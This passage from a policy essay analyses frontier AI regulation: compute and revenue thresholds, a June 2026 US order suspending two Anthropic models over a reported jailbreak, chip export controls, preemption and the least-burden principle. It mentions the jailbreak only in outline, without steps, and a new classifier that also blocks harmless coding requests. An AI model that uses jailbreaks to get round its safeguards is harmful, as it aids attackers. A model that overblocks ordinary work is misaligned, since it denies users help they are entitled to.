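According to Frazier, start-ups dispute that these revenue thresholds spare them higher compliance costs. He gives no evidence for the claim, and later lists revenue-based hurdles among the measures that do little for safety. The start-ups could plausibly be right, though. A large customer may ask a small supplier for the same paperwork that the law requires of large companies. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a start-up may lose its exemption if a large company acquires it. A founder may also have to pay a lawyer to confirm that none of several state laws applies.

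These costs are real but small compared with the cost of the duties themselves, and a company far below the compute threshold should be able to tell quickly that the law doesn't cover it. Start-ups may have better grounds for complaint about other AI laws, such as those on hiring or chatbots, which often have no such threshold. The claim that SB 53 raises start-ups' legal costs is plausible but unmeasured. A researcher could test it by comparing the legal spending of AI start-ups inside and outside California before and after January 2026.

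The opposite objection is that an exempt company may build something dangerous. A revenue threshold misses rich laboratories that sell nothing, and it will miss more companies over time as training gets cheaper. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $400 million today would cost about $50 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. More companies with modest revenue could then afford it.

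An exemption for smaller companies is safest where the danger comes only from the newest and largest models. Some risks, such as competent help with a biological weapon, begin at a fixed level of ability, which smaller companies will reach a few years after the largest ones. Lawmakers could keep the exemption from paperwork and still apply a few basic duties, such as reporting a theft of model weights, to anyone whose model shows dangerous abilities in testing. Some small companies would then bear a burden, but only because their own models were a source of the risk.

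### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026 an American government measure aimed at a single company showed how much such measures can hurt other people. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who used it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

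At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who was querying Fable 5 about once a minute with a script, lost access at 9:59 that evening, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Customers had no public warning before the announcement.

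*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the department probably relied on a rule that treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The department can impose such a control at once by letter, without the usual public consultation. Washington had used this power to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It is doubtful that the power fits this use. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also calls the regulations a strained fit.

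The damage was worse because the restriction fit the risk poorly. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Nationality was therefore the wrong way to separate dangerous users from harmless ones, and in practice the company could not separate users by nationality.

Security teams lost a tool they had been using to find flaws before attackers did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Within two days, more than a hundred technology and security executives had written to the government to ask it to lift the ban. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that a blunt restriction could slow repairs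 and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

Allies also lost access. Many close US partners were already relying on Mythos, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Chatham House reports that the EU had negotiated for weeks and lost the offer of access within days of receiving it.

Foreign staff were also bystanders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rules don't treat as foreign, so Graylin and Rosenwasser go too far in concluding that the ban locked most engineers out of their own models. Still, as Rozenshtein points out, a ban on foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to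 fix the problem.

The government lifted the controls in stages. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the letter, which also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

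Officials may have meant to shut out Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they wanted to stop the release for everybody and used export law because it was available. It cites an official who wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. If that account is right, the order worked as planned, and officials had accepted that harmless users would lose access. Those users were still not the source of the risk, so the damage to them was still collateral.

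How far the collateral damage was justified depends on what the order prevented, which the two sides dispute. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in the report by Amazon, the partner. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack.

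If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, and the order did almost nothing to improve safety. Anthropic was not a neutral tester, but it named the models so that others could repeat the tests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of legal limits, and accepts that the government's action may have been legitimate.

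The order did have one lasting effect on safety. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company says the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, so ordinary programmers still bear part of the burden.

The losses were smaller than they may appear. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. Users had to rely on the next best model instead of the newest for under three weeks. That could matter a great deal to security teams racing attackers to find the same flaws, but it was probably just an annoyance for most other customers.

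The harm to trust may last longer. Kahn reports that businesses, especially in Europe, concluded that they needed alternatives to American models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order, and they treat this and two other launches as responses to it. A frontier model can't be trained in a day, so at most the order affected the timing and marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models had reached about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. That rise began in late 2024, so it can't be used to measure the effect of a letter sent in June 2026. So far the evidence of lost trust consists of open letters, advertisements and conversations with customers. A count of contracts that customers cancelled or moved would be much better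 evidence.

The government kept controlling releases afterwards. At its request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the administration approved a wider launch on 8 July. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models, but it didn't publish the text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, one that operates without a statute. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This secrecy adds to the collateral damage, because customers and allies can't prepare for rules they can't read.

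Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not cover open models. This protects publishers and researchers who pose no danger, but it also leaves out the models whose safeguards users can most easily remove.

The June order was narrow by most measures. It named one company and two models and lasted less than three weeks. It still hurt many people because a few developers supply models to so many others, and because the order took effect before anyone could adjust. A licence for trusted partners arrived after two weeks but could have come on the first day.

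### Harm from leaving AI alone

Failures in AI development can also hurt people who never chose to take part in it. The Hugging Face incident was a mild example. A hospital that loses its records to a criminal using a model without safeguards is a bystander, just as a start-up is when it loses access to a safeguarded model. Economists call such harm an externality, because the developer makes money from the release while somebody else bears part of the risk.

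Strictly, these harms are not collateral damage, because a rule doesn't cause them. But anyone who objects to a rule for the sake of bystanders has to care about them. Let $C$ be the harm that a rule is expected to do to bystanders, $H$ the harm that an accident or attack would do to them, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ the probabilities of that event without the rule and with it. Bystanders as a group come out ahead if

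$$(p_0 - p_1) \times H > C$$

Suppose a three-week suspension costs harmless users $300 million and the attack it might prevent would cost $30 billion. The suspension is worth it for them only if it lowers the probability of the attack by more than one percentage point. If attackers can get the same help from other models, the suspension barely changes that probability and isn't worth it, however frightening the attack. So Anthropic's tests on weaker models matter more to the case than the number of customers it had to cut off.

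A fair count would measure each loss against what people would otherwise have had. Under the June order, users lost the difference in value between two models, not the full value of AI. The count would separate losses from transfers, since a sale that moves from Anthropic to Z.ai hurts one company and helps another. It would include products that nobody launched and research that started late, which are easy to miss because no one files a complaint about them. It would also weigh these losses against the attacks and accidents that a rule prevented, which are just as hard to see.

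An assessment of collateral damage should also record who bears each loss, because a total can hide a bad distribution. A patient who gets a treatment late because of a rule doesn't benefit when the same rule prevents a cyberattack on a bank. Regulators could make some of these losses easier to measure by publishing how long each review delays a release and asking developers how often their safeguards block harmless requests.

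## Simplicity: clear rules and what they miss

An exemption for people or companies the law isn't aimed at also adds a clause that somebody has to interpret. How much this complicates the law depends on what "simple" means, and people use the word in at least three ways. A law can be simple because it requires little, such as one published safety plan a year, because it draws a clear line that anyone can apply, like a speed limit, or because it replaces many laws with one.

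A law can be uniform, short or predictable without being all three. The EU AI Act gave 27 countries a single set of rules, but it runs to 113 articles. SB 1047 stated its duty of reasonable care in a few words, but no developer could know in advance what that duty would require.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a speed limit of 55 miles per hour a rule and a duty to drive safely a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, while a court or an official sets a standard's content afterwards, when judging what somebody did. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate matter, since rules can be complicated, as in a tax code, and a standard can be as short as "act reasonably."

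Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people have to guess what they mean and courts have to decide each case afresh. Let $F_R$ and $F_S$ be the costs of writing a rule and a standard, $a_R$ and $a_S$ the costs of applying each one once, and $n$ the number of times people apply the law. The rule is cheaper overall if

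$$n \times (a_S - a_R) > F_R - F_S$$

If a rule costs $10 million more to write but saves $100,000 each time someone uses it, it pays for itself after 100 uses. Those uses include every time a company asks its lawyers what the law requires, so they can far outnumber court cases.

Thousands of companies need to know whether a frontier AI law covers them, so Kaplow's reasoning favours a rule for deciding who is covered. It favours a standard for what those companies must do, because only a handful need to know how to secure a frontier model and the best answer changes every year. SB 53 comes close to this by using a FLOP threshold to decide who is covered and having developers write their own safety frameworks. But a court may settle a standard's meaning only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first case is a catastrophe.

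A clear line will usually fit its purpose imperfectly. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even where it gives the wrong result. A minimum driving age of sixteen excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and allows some reckless adults to drive. Schauer says a clear line is likely, though not certain, to be over- or under-inclusive, and that this is more likely for large categories than for small ones. If officials made an exception whenever the line fitted badly, it would become a rule of thumb that people could no longer rely on.

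Correcting the two kinds of misfit also takes different degrees of authority. Schauer imagines a restaurant that bans dogs. Letting in a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest use of discretion, but using the ban to keep out pigs and bears asserts more authority. Similarly, an official who excuses a harmless large model from a duty claims less power than one who imposes the duty on a small model that the legislature never mentioned. Lawmakers who want to cover dangerous models below a threshold should say so in the law.

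### When crude rules beat refined ones

Poor fit is a weaker objection to simple rules if complicated rules often fit no better, as Haldane and Madouros (2012) argue in *The dog and the frisbee*. Andrew Haldane was in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, where Vasileios Madouros was an economist. Their title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze roughly constant. They argue that when nobody knows the true probabilities, a complicated rule tuned to past data fits noise as well as real patterns (overfitting), so it does badly on new cases.

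Haldane and Madouros's main evidence comes from bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. International rules let large banks use their own models to weight each asset by its estimated risk, which might require a big bank to estimate thousands of quantities. The leverage ratio is just capital divided by total assets. They took about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, and compared how well each measure distinguished the 37 that later failed or needed government help. The risk-weighted ratios of the 37 and the survivors did not differ significantly, but the 37 had significantly lower leverage ratios, by 1.2 percentage points on average.

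Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, by contrast, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. One possible reason is that American banks already faced a leverage limit, which may have pushed them into riskier assets. Another is that risk-weighting works where risks are easier to estimate. But even for these banks, a model with five indicators needed a lot of data. When Haldane and Madouros fitted it to samples of 100 banks, it predicted other banks' failures worse than any of the five indicators did alone. With samples of 1,000, it still predicted them worse than a single measure of liquidity did.

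Regulators of frontier AI have far less data than that, since no model has yet caused a disaster of the size these laws address. That is a good reason to distrust an elaborate risk score, but also to be cautious about any simple substitute. Nobody can yet check a compute threshold against a record like the 37 failures Haldane and Madouros used to check the leverage ratio.

They also accept that people adapt to whatever a regulator measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A bank that faces only a leverage limit can take more risk with each dollar of assets. They suggest putting the two ratios on a more equal footing, so that a bank could not satisfy the rules by gaming one of them.

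Haldane was arguing for simpler regulation, not lighter regulation. Rehm reported in *U.K.'s Haldane* that many people had misunderstood the speech, and that Haldane was offering banks simpler rules in exchange for structural reform. A minimum leverage ratio is a very simple rule, but the speech estimates that the largest banks would have needed a ratio above 7 percent to guard against failure in the crisis, more than twice the new international minimum of 3 percent.

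### Working out a model's training compute

The compute threshold is frontier AI's closest equivalent to a leverage ratio. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. American state laws use 10²⁶, a figure that first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked.

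Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the numbers. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The factor of six in the usual approximation arises because, for each token, each parameter takes about two operations while the model makes a prediction, and about four more while the training software works backwards through the network to see how to adjust it. So

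$$C \approx 6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the European compute threshold, but only 38 percent of the threshold in the American laws.

Developers can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, does this to show where the models stand under European law. One stage of the work used 16 chips, each with a top speed of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 10,674 seconds at 30 percent of that speed, which comes to 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total for the larger Thomson model is 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 5 percent of the European threshold.

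That total depends on how much of the chips' capacity was used. If the developers had assumed 30 percent for every stage, their estimate would have been less than half as large. This makes no difference to a model so far below the threshold, but it could decide the legal status of a model close to it.

Outsiders have much rougher figures. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI may estimate training compute from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In a list that runs to mid-2025, it found 33 models probably above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that were probably below but that it could not rule out. Regulators can demand the developer's own figures, but they have to take them largely on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no independent technical mechanism exists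 for verifying them.

### Why the number goes out of date

A threshold set by a legislature stays fixed while the technology changes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about two publicly available models were above 10²⁶ FLOP in April 2025, and about 30 were above 10²⁵. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10²⁶ (90 percent interval: 45 to 148) and 165 above 10²⁵. Epoch AI expects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2030.

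By then many of the models over the threshold will be well behind the frontier. A law meant only for the newest and largest models would need a higher threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports one recommendation to raise the European one to 10²⁶. The Act allows updates to the threshold but has no automatic formula for them.

Better algorithms push in the other direction, because they reduce the compute needed for any given ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of this reduction ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. If a danger begins at a fixed level of ability, the compute threshold meant to catch it has to come down over time.

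So one danger may call for a higher number and another for a lower one, and no single threshold can suit both.

It is uncertain how quickly algorithmic progress will let developers below a compute threshold build the kind of models it was meant to cover. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. One is the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other is a better balance between model size and training data. Both help much more at large scale than at small scale. If that is right, a developer with little compute gains less from progress than the headline rates suggest. However, the analysis relies partly on extrapolation and stops in 2023.

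Developers can also save training compute by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and then 10²⁴ to distill it into a small one. The small model may do nearly as well on many tasks, but its own training run used only a hundredth of the American threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists three other ways to gain ability with less training compute: extensive fine-tuning, enlarging an existing model, and using more computation when people use the model.

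That last method is awkward for a law about training, because it happens after training ends. A model can write a hundred answers and choose the best, or reason for an hour before it replies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ FLOP of training if the model uses enough computation when it answers. None of the threshold regimes Ansari compares attaches any duty to that computation.

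*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also describes a big challenge to thresholds here, but it notes that many of these techniques reach a plateau, so a GPT-4-level model might miss most of the benefit of 100,000 times more computation. Getting past a plateau takes substantial research, which gives regulators some protection against amateurs but much less against a well-staffed laboratory.

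European law partly remedies this by allowing the Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute was below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for designating a biology model that took only about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Schauer's restaurant has no explicit power of this kind. However, the power also means that a developer can no longer be sure of its legal position just by calculating its training compute.

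Amodei has a related worry about fixed lines, based on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. The company found it very easy to draw lines that seem important beforehand but "turn out to be silly in retrospect". A company can revise its policy fairly quickly, but amending a statute can take years.

Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for initially identifying models that might be dangerous, but are not enough to regulate AI on their own. That seems right. A sensible design would use the threshold to trigger light duties, such as notifying a regulator and running a standard set of tests, and use the test results to decide who faces heavier ones. Misclassifying a model would then do much less harm to its developer or the public.

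### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would instead regulate the large developer as a company, roughly as governments supervise banks and insurers. They would decide which companies to cover by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development, and suggest $1 billion as one possible threshold.

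This avoids several problems with counting FLOP. A company above the threshold is covered whether it gains capability from a bigger training run, distillation or more computation at the time of use. It also suits risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as poor security or careless internal use of unreleased systems. And the company doesn't have to reassess its legal status for every model it trains.

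However, spending on AI research can also be hard to measure. A large technology company may use the same chips for AI research, advertising and cloud customers, and its accountants would have some freedom to decide what counts as AI research. A company test also misses a small firm that distils a large company's model without permission, or one that finds a much cheaper way to train. In both cases, regulators would not be supervising the company that had the dangerous model.

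Lawmakers can combine the compute and revenue tests in different ways. California's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both, which spares more harmless companies but also leaves out more developers that the law should cover. A law that applied to anyone who met either test would cover those developers, along with more harmless companies. The July text of the FRONTIER Act was a compromise that put basic duties on anyone above the compute line and heavier ones on developers that also had enough money.

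### Are chip export controls simple, and do they work?

Amodei writes that chip export controls "are simple and appear to mostly just work". He wants a simple policy of selling no advanced chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, but the United States' current policy is much less simple.

The first version of the US export controls on AI chips for China, in October 2022, set limits on a chip's processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed versions with slower connections that stayed within the limits. The Commerce Department rewrote the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit, the H20. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. The government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer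 to let them resume. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also make an exception for the more powerful H200, allowing sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the department moved to reviewing those sales case by case.

Smugglers have also evaded the controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the trade is secret. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

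If one company had run all 140,000 chips together for 90 days at 40 percent of top speed, it could have trained a model with about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming every chip was an Nvidia H100 capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is roughly what Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, the first model in its dataset above 10²⁶. In practice many buyers would have shared the chips, so the median estimate gives only an upper limit for one training run, but the leak is still substantial.

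Some evidence also suggests that the controls have had an effect. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, plausibly in part because of restrictions on chipmaking tools. But Chinese chipmakers were already behind before 2022, and comparing two sites doesn't show how much computing capacity each country has. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad.

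It is therefore fair to say that the chip controls "mostly just work" if the aim is to keep China's supply of compute well below America's, but doubtful if the aim is to stop Chinese developers from training powerful models at all. The idea behind the controls is "simple", though the regulations are less so. The controls also benefit from a bottleneck that few other AI rules have, because advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. A rule about algorithms or model weights would have no such bottleneck.

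### When simplicity conflicts with sparing bystanders

The June 2026 order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also relied on export controls. It barred foreign nationals, which was a simpler rule than any of the chip rules, and that simplicity was part of the reason it hurt so many people. When the government later readmitted listed organisations and certain foreign employees, the order became less harmful but more complicated.

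Bans involve the same trade-off. Haldane and Madouros like prohibitions because "Thou shalt not" is harder to get wrong than permission that depends on a bank's own risk model. Yet they note that the consultation document for the American ban on banks trading for their own profit ran to 298 pages. They thought a cleaner break between types of bank would work better than a ban with so many sub-clauses. A cleaner break would also have disrupted ordinary banking more.

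A ban on dangerous AI training also has to specify which training it forbids. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would forbid training above a compute threshold, and their thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the strictest proposal would have forbidden that training run. The two loosest would have allowed every model for which Epoch AI's list gives a figure, including Grok-3. A ban on "superintelligence" that didn't use compute would have to define the term, which is harder than setting a threshold.

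Besides its main limit, even the strictest proposal has a separate limit for further training of existing models, a lower threshold at which training would need monitoring or a licence, and another threshold for clusters equivalent to 16 H100 chips. Each addition deals with a real way around the main limit.

Exemptions also complicate a rule quickly. Three yes-or-no exemptions can sort developers into as many as eight groups, each with its own duties. But most people usually need to answer only one question. A university that trains models with a ten-thousandth of the threshold compute needs to read only the first clause. The complexity falls on companies near a boundary and on the largest developers, which can afford lawyers.

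Lawmakers who want both simplicity and little collateral damage should therefore keep the test for who is covered as simple as possible and put any complications in the rules for those it covers. This won't help a company just above the threshold or customers who lose a model because of a rule that binds only their supplier.

### One rule in place of many

Both Europe and the United States have tried to simplify AI law by putting fewer authorities or legislatures in charge. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in its Digital Omnibus package. The changes would postpone the duties on high-risk uses of AI, extend some of the relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and give the Commission's AI Office more of the supervision of products built on general-purpose models. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally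 agreed to move the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

The package did not change the main duties on frontier models. Much of the rest eases the burden on companies more than it simplifies the rules, since a company that must meet the same requirement sixteen months later still has as much to understand. The change in supervision is a better example of simplification, because a company that deals with one office instead of several national authorities has fewer interpretations of the law to follow.

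In the United States the argument is about preemption. Supporters say that one federal rule would be simpler than fifty state rules, and that a developer can't sensibly build a different model for each state. Trump made this case in a December 2025 executive order that called for a national framework, but the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

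Three of the fifty states have enacted laws on frontier AI, and these laws are similar enough that a developer could write one safety framework for all of them and send incident reports by the earliest deadline. The argument that differing state laws burden companies is stronger for laws on hiring software or chatbots, where states differ more and small companies often have to comply. It would also become stronger for frontier AI if states adopted contradictory requirements, for example if one state made developers publish test results that another made them keep secret.

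Preemption can also create complexity. Under the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, companies and states could have spent years in court over whether a law on, say, training data or chatbot safety counted as regulating the development of models. A mistake in a single national rule also affects every state. If California sets its threshold badly, New York can choose another and legislators can compare the results, but they can't make that comparison when one federal threshold applies everywhere. But federal officials can see classified intelligence about threats, which state officials generally can't, so they may be better able to choose the threshold.

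States and Congress could get much of the benefit without preemption by using the same definitions and accepting a single filing. Otherwise, a developer could end up with one more set of rules than it has now, because the federal bills pending in December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place.

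## The least burden necessary

Common definitions and a single filing would reduce a developer's paperwork without reducing safety, so hardly anyone objects to them. Most choices between rules are harder, because the lighter rule leaves more risk. Under the minimum burden principle, a government should then choose the measure that burdens people least among those that achieve its aim.

### The principle as a formula

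Let $m$ be a measure that a government could adopt, $B(m)$ the burden it puts on people, and $R(m)$ the risk that remains once it is in force. Let $r$ be the highest risk the government will tolerate. The principle is then

$$\text{minimise } B(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(m) \le r$$

A measure that leaves too much risk is ruled out, however light its burden. Burden matters only in choosing among the remaining measures.

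The following example has four measures against some AI catastrophe, and all its numbers are invented. Burdens are in dollars a year, and risks are the chance of the catastrophe in a year.

| Measure | Yearly burden, $B(m)$ | Remaining risk, $R(m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | $0.1 billion | 2% |
| Testing | $1 billion | 1.5% |
| Licensing | $10 billion | 0.8% |
| Halt | $200 billion | 0.2% |

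If a government tolerates a risk of 1.5 percent, transparency is not enough and it has to choose testing. If it tolerates only 1 percent, testing is not enough either, and licensing is the lightest measure that works. At 0.5 percent only the halt works, so a principle that sounds moderate recommends a burden of $200 billion a year. At 0.1 percent none of the measures is enough.

Two people can therefore accept the principle and every number in the table and still disagree about whether to halt AI development. The formula does not determine $r$, so somebody has to choose it on other grounds.

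The answer can also change abruptly. If licensing turns out to leave a risk of 1.1 percent instead of 0.8, a government with a limit of 1 percent has to go from a burden of $10 billion to one of $200 billion. The answer depends just as much on which measures are considered. Suppose someone designs a stricter form of licensing that costs $30 billion and leaves a risk of 0.4 percent. At a limit of 0.5 percent, it would replace the halt and save $170 billion a year. A regulator who wants a halt can make it look necessary by leaving out such options, and a lobbyist who doesn't want one can exaggerate how well licensing works.

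Cost-benefit analysis sets no fixed limit on risk. The analyst puts a money value $V$ on the catastrophe and chooses the measure $m$ with the lowest total of $B(m) + R(m) \times V$. If the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, the totals are about $100 billion for transparency, $76 billion for testing, $50 billion for licensing and $210 billion for the halt. The analyst would therefore choose licensing, regardless of what level of risk had been declared tolerable. The halt would have the lowest total only if the catastrophe cost more than about $32 trillion.

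The minimum burden principle still puts a price on disaster through the choice of $r$, although it seems to avoid doing so, which is part of its appeal when the disaster might be human extinction. A government that sets its limit at 0.5 percent instead of 1 will pay an extra $190 billion a year to remove 0.6 percentage points of risk. That is worthwhile only if it values avoiding the catastrophe at $32 trillion or more.

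### Three ways to read it

People who ask for the least burden necessary can have different rules in mind. Under that formula, the government sets its limit and then looks for the lightest measure that meets it.

A weaker rule is a tie-breaker, which prefers the lighter of two measures only if it works at least as well as the heavier one. In the table, every heavier measure leaves less risk, so a tie-breaker wouldn't rule out any of them. A tie-breaker is hard to object to, but it would mostly just rule out burdens that don't reduce risk.

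The principle can also be a presumption against regulating, under which a regulator has to prove that lighter measures would fail before it imposes a heavier one. This matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and the best estimate of the risk under testing is 1.5 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 percent. A government that goes by best estimates would adopt licensing. Under the presumption, it would first have to prove that testing leaves a risk above 1 percent, and because it can't, it would stay with testing. If the law instead required developers to prove that testing was enough, they couldn't do so either, and the government would adopt licensing.

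Amodei's phrase about getting the job done applies when choosing among effective measures. His request for stronger evidence of danger before governments go much further is more like a presumption against doing so. Frazier, writing for Lawfare, uses the phrase to criticize state AI laws that lack sunset clauses, which would make a law expire unless the legislature renewed it. A sunset clause gives legislators a chance to fix a rule that turned out more burdensome than they intended, but the protection lapses if they can't agree.

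### Relatives in existing law

European Union law applies a proportionality test to the EU's own institutions. A measure must be suitable for its aim and necessary, meaning that no less onerous measure would achieve the aim as well. Its disadvantages must also not be out of proportion to the aim. The necessity step does little more than select the least onerous of equally effective measures, because judges generally accept the level of protection that the legislature chose. The last step goes further than requiring the least burden necessary, since a court could use it to reject even the least onerous effective measure if its disadvantages were too great.

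EU judges apply the test leniently to legislation that involves complex policy choices. In *Fedesa* (1990), a veterinary medicine trade group and several companies challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals, arguing that informing consumers would have been enough. The European Court of Justice agreed that lawmakers had to use the least onerous of the appropriate measures, but said it would overturn a measure in this field only if the measure was "manifestly inappropriate". It upheld the ban.

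This test already applies to frontier AI. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, and allows it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, in each case "where necessary and appropriate". A company facing a recall could argue in the EU's courts that better safeguards would have dealt with the risk.

The American "least restrictive means" test is much harder for a government to pass, but it protects only certain rights. It applies, for example, when a law restricts speech because of its content or when a federal measure substantially burdens religious practice. The government must have a compelling interest and must prove that no less restrictive means would serve it. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring cable companies to either fully scramble sexual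 channels or show them only late at night. The government hadn't proved that a less restrictive option, blocking the channels for households that asked, would be ineffective.

That is the strictest form of the presumption reading. Courts would ordinarily apply a far more lenient test to a duty to protect model weights from theft, requiring only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose. A rule about what a model may say, or whether a developer may publish its weights, could raise free speech questions that American courts have not settled.

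American agencies work under a milder instruction. Executive Order 12866, signed by President Clinton in 1993, directs them to tailor their rules to "impose the least burden on society, consistent with obtaining regulatory objectives". President Obama's order on regulatory review, in the Federal Register (2011), repeats the clause. It separately requires that a rule's benefits justify its costs, so a rule with benefits far above its costs could still violate the least-burden clause if a less burdensome rule would meet the same objective.

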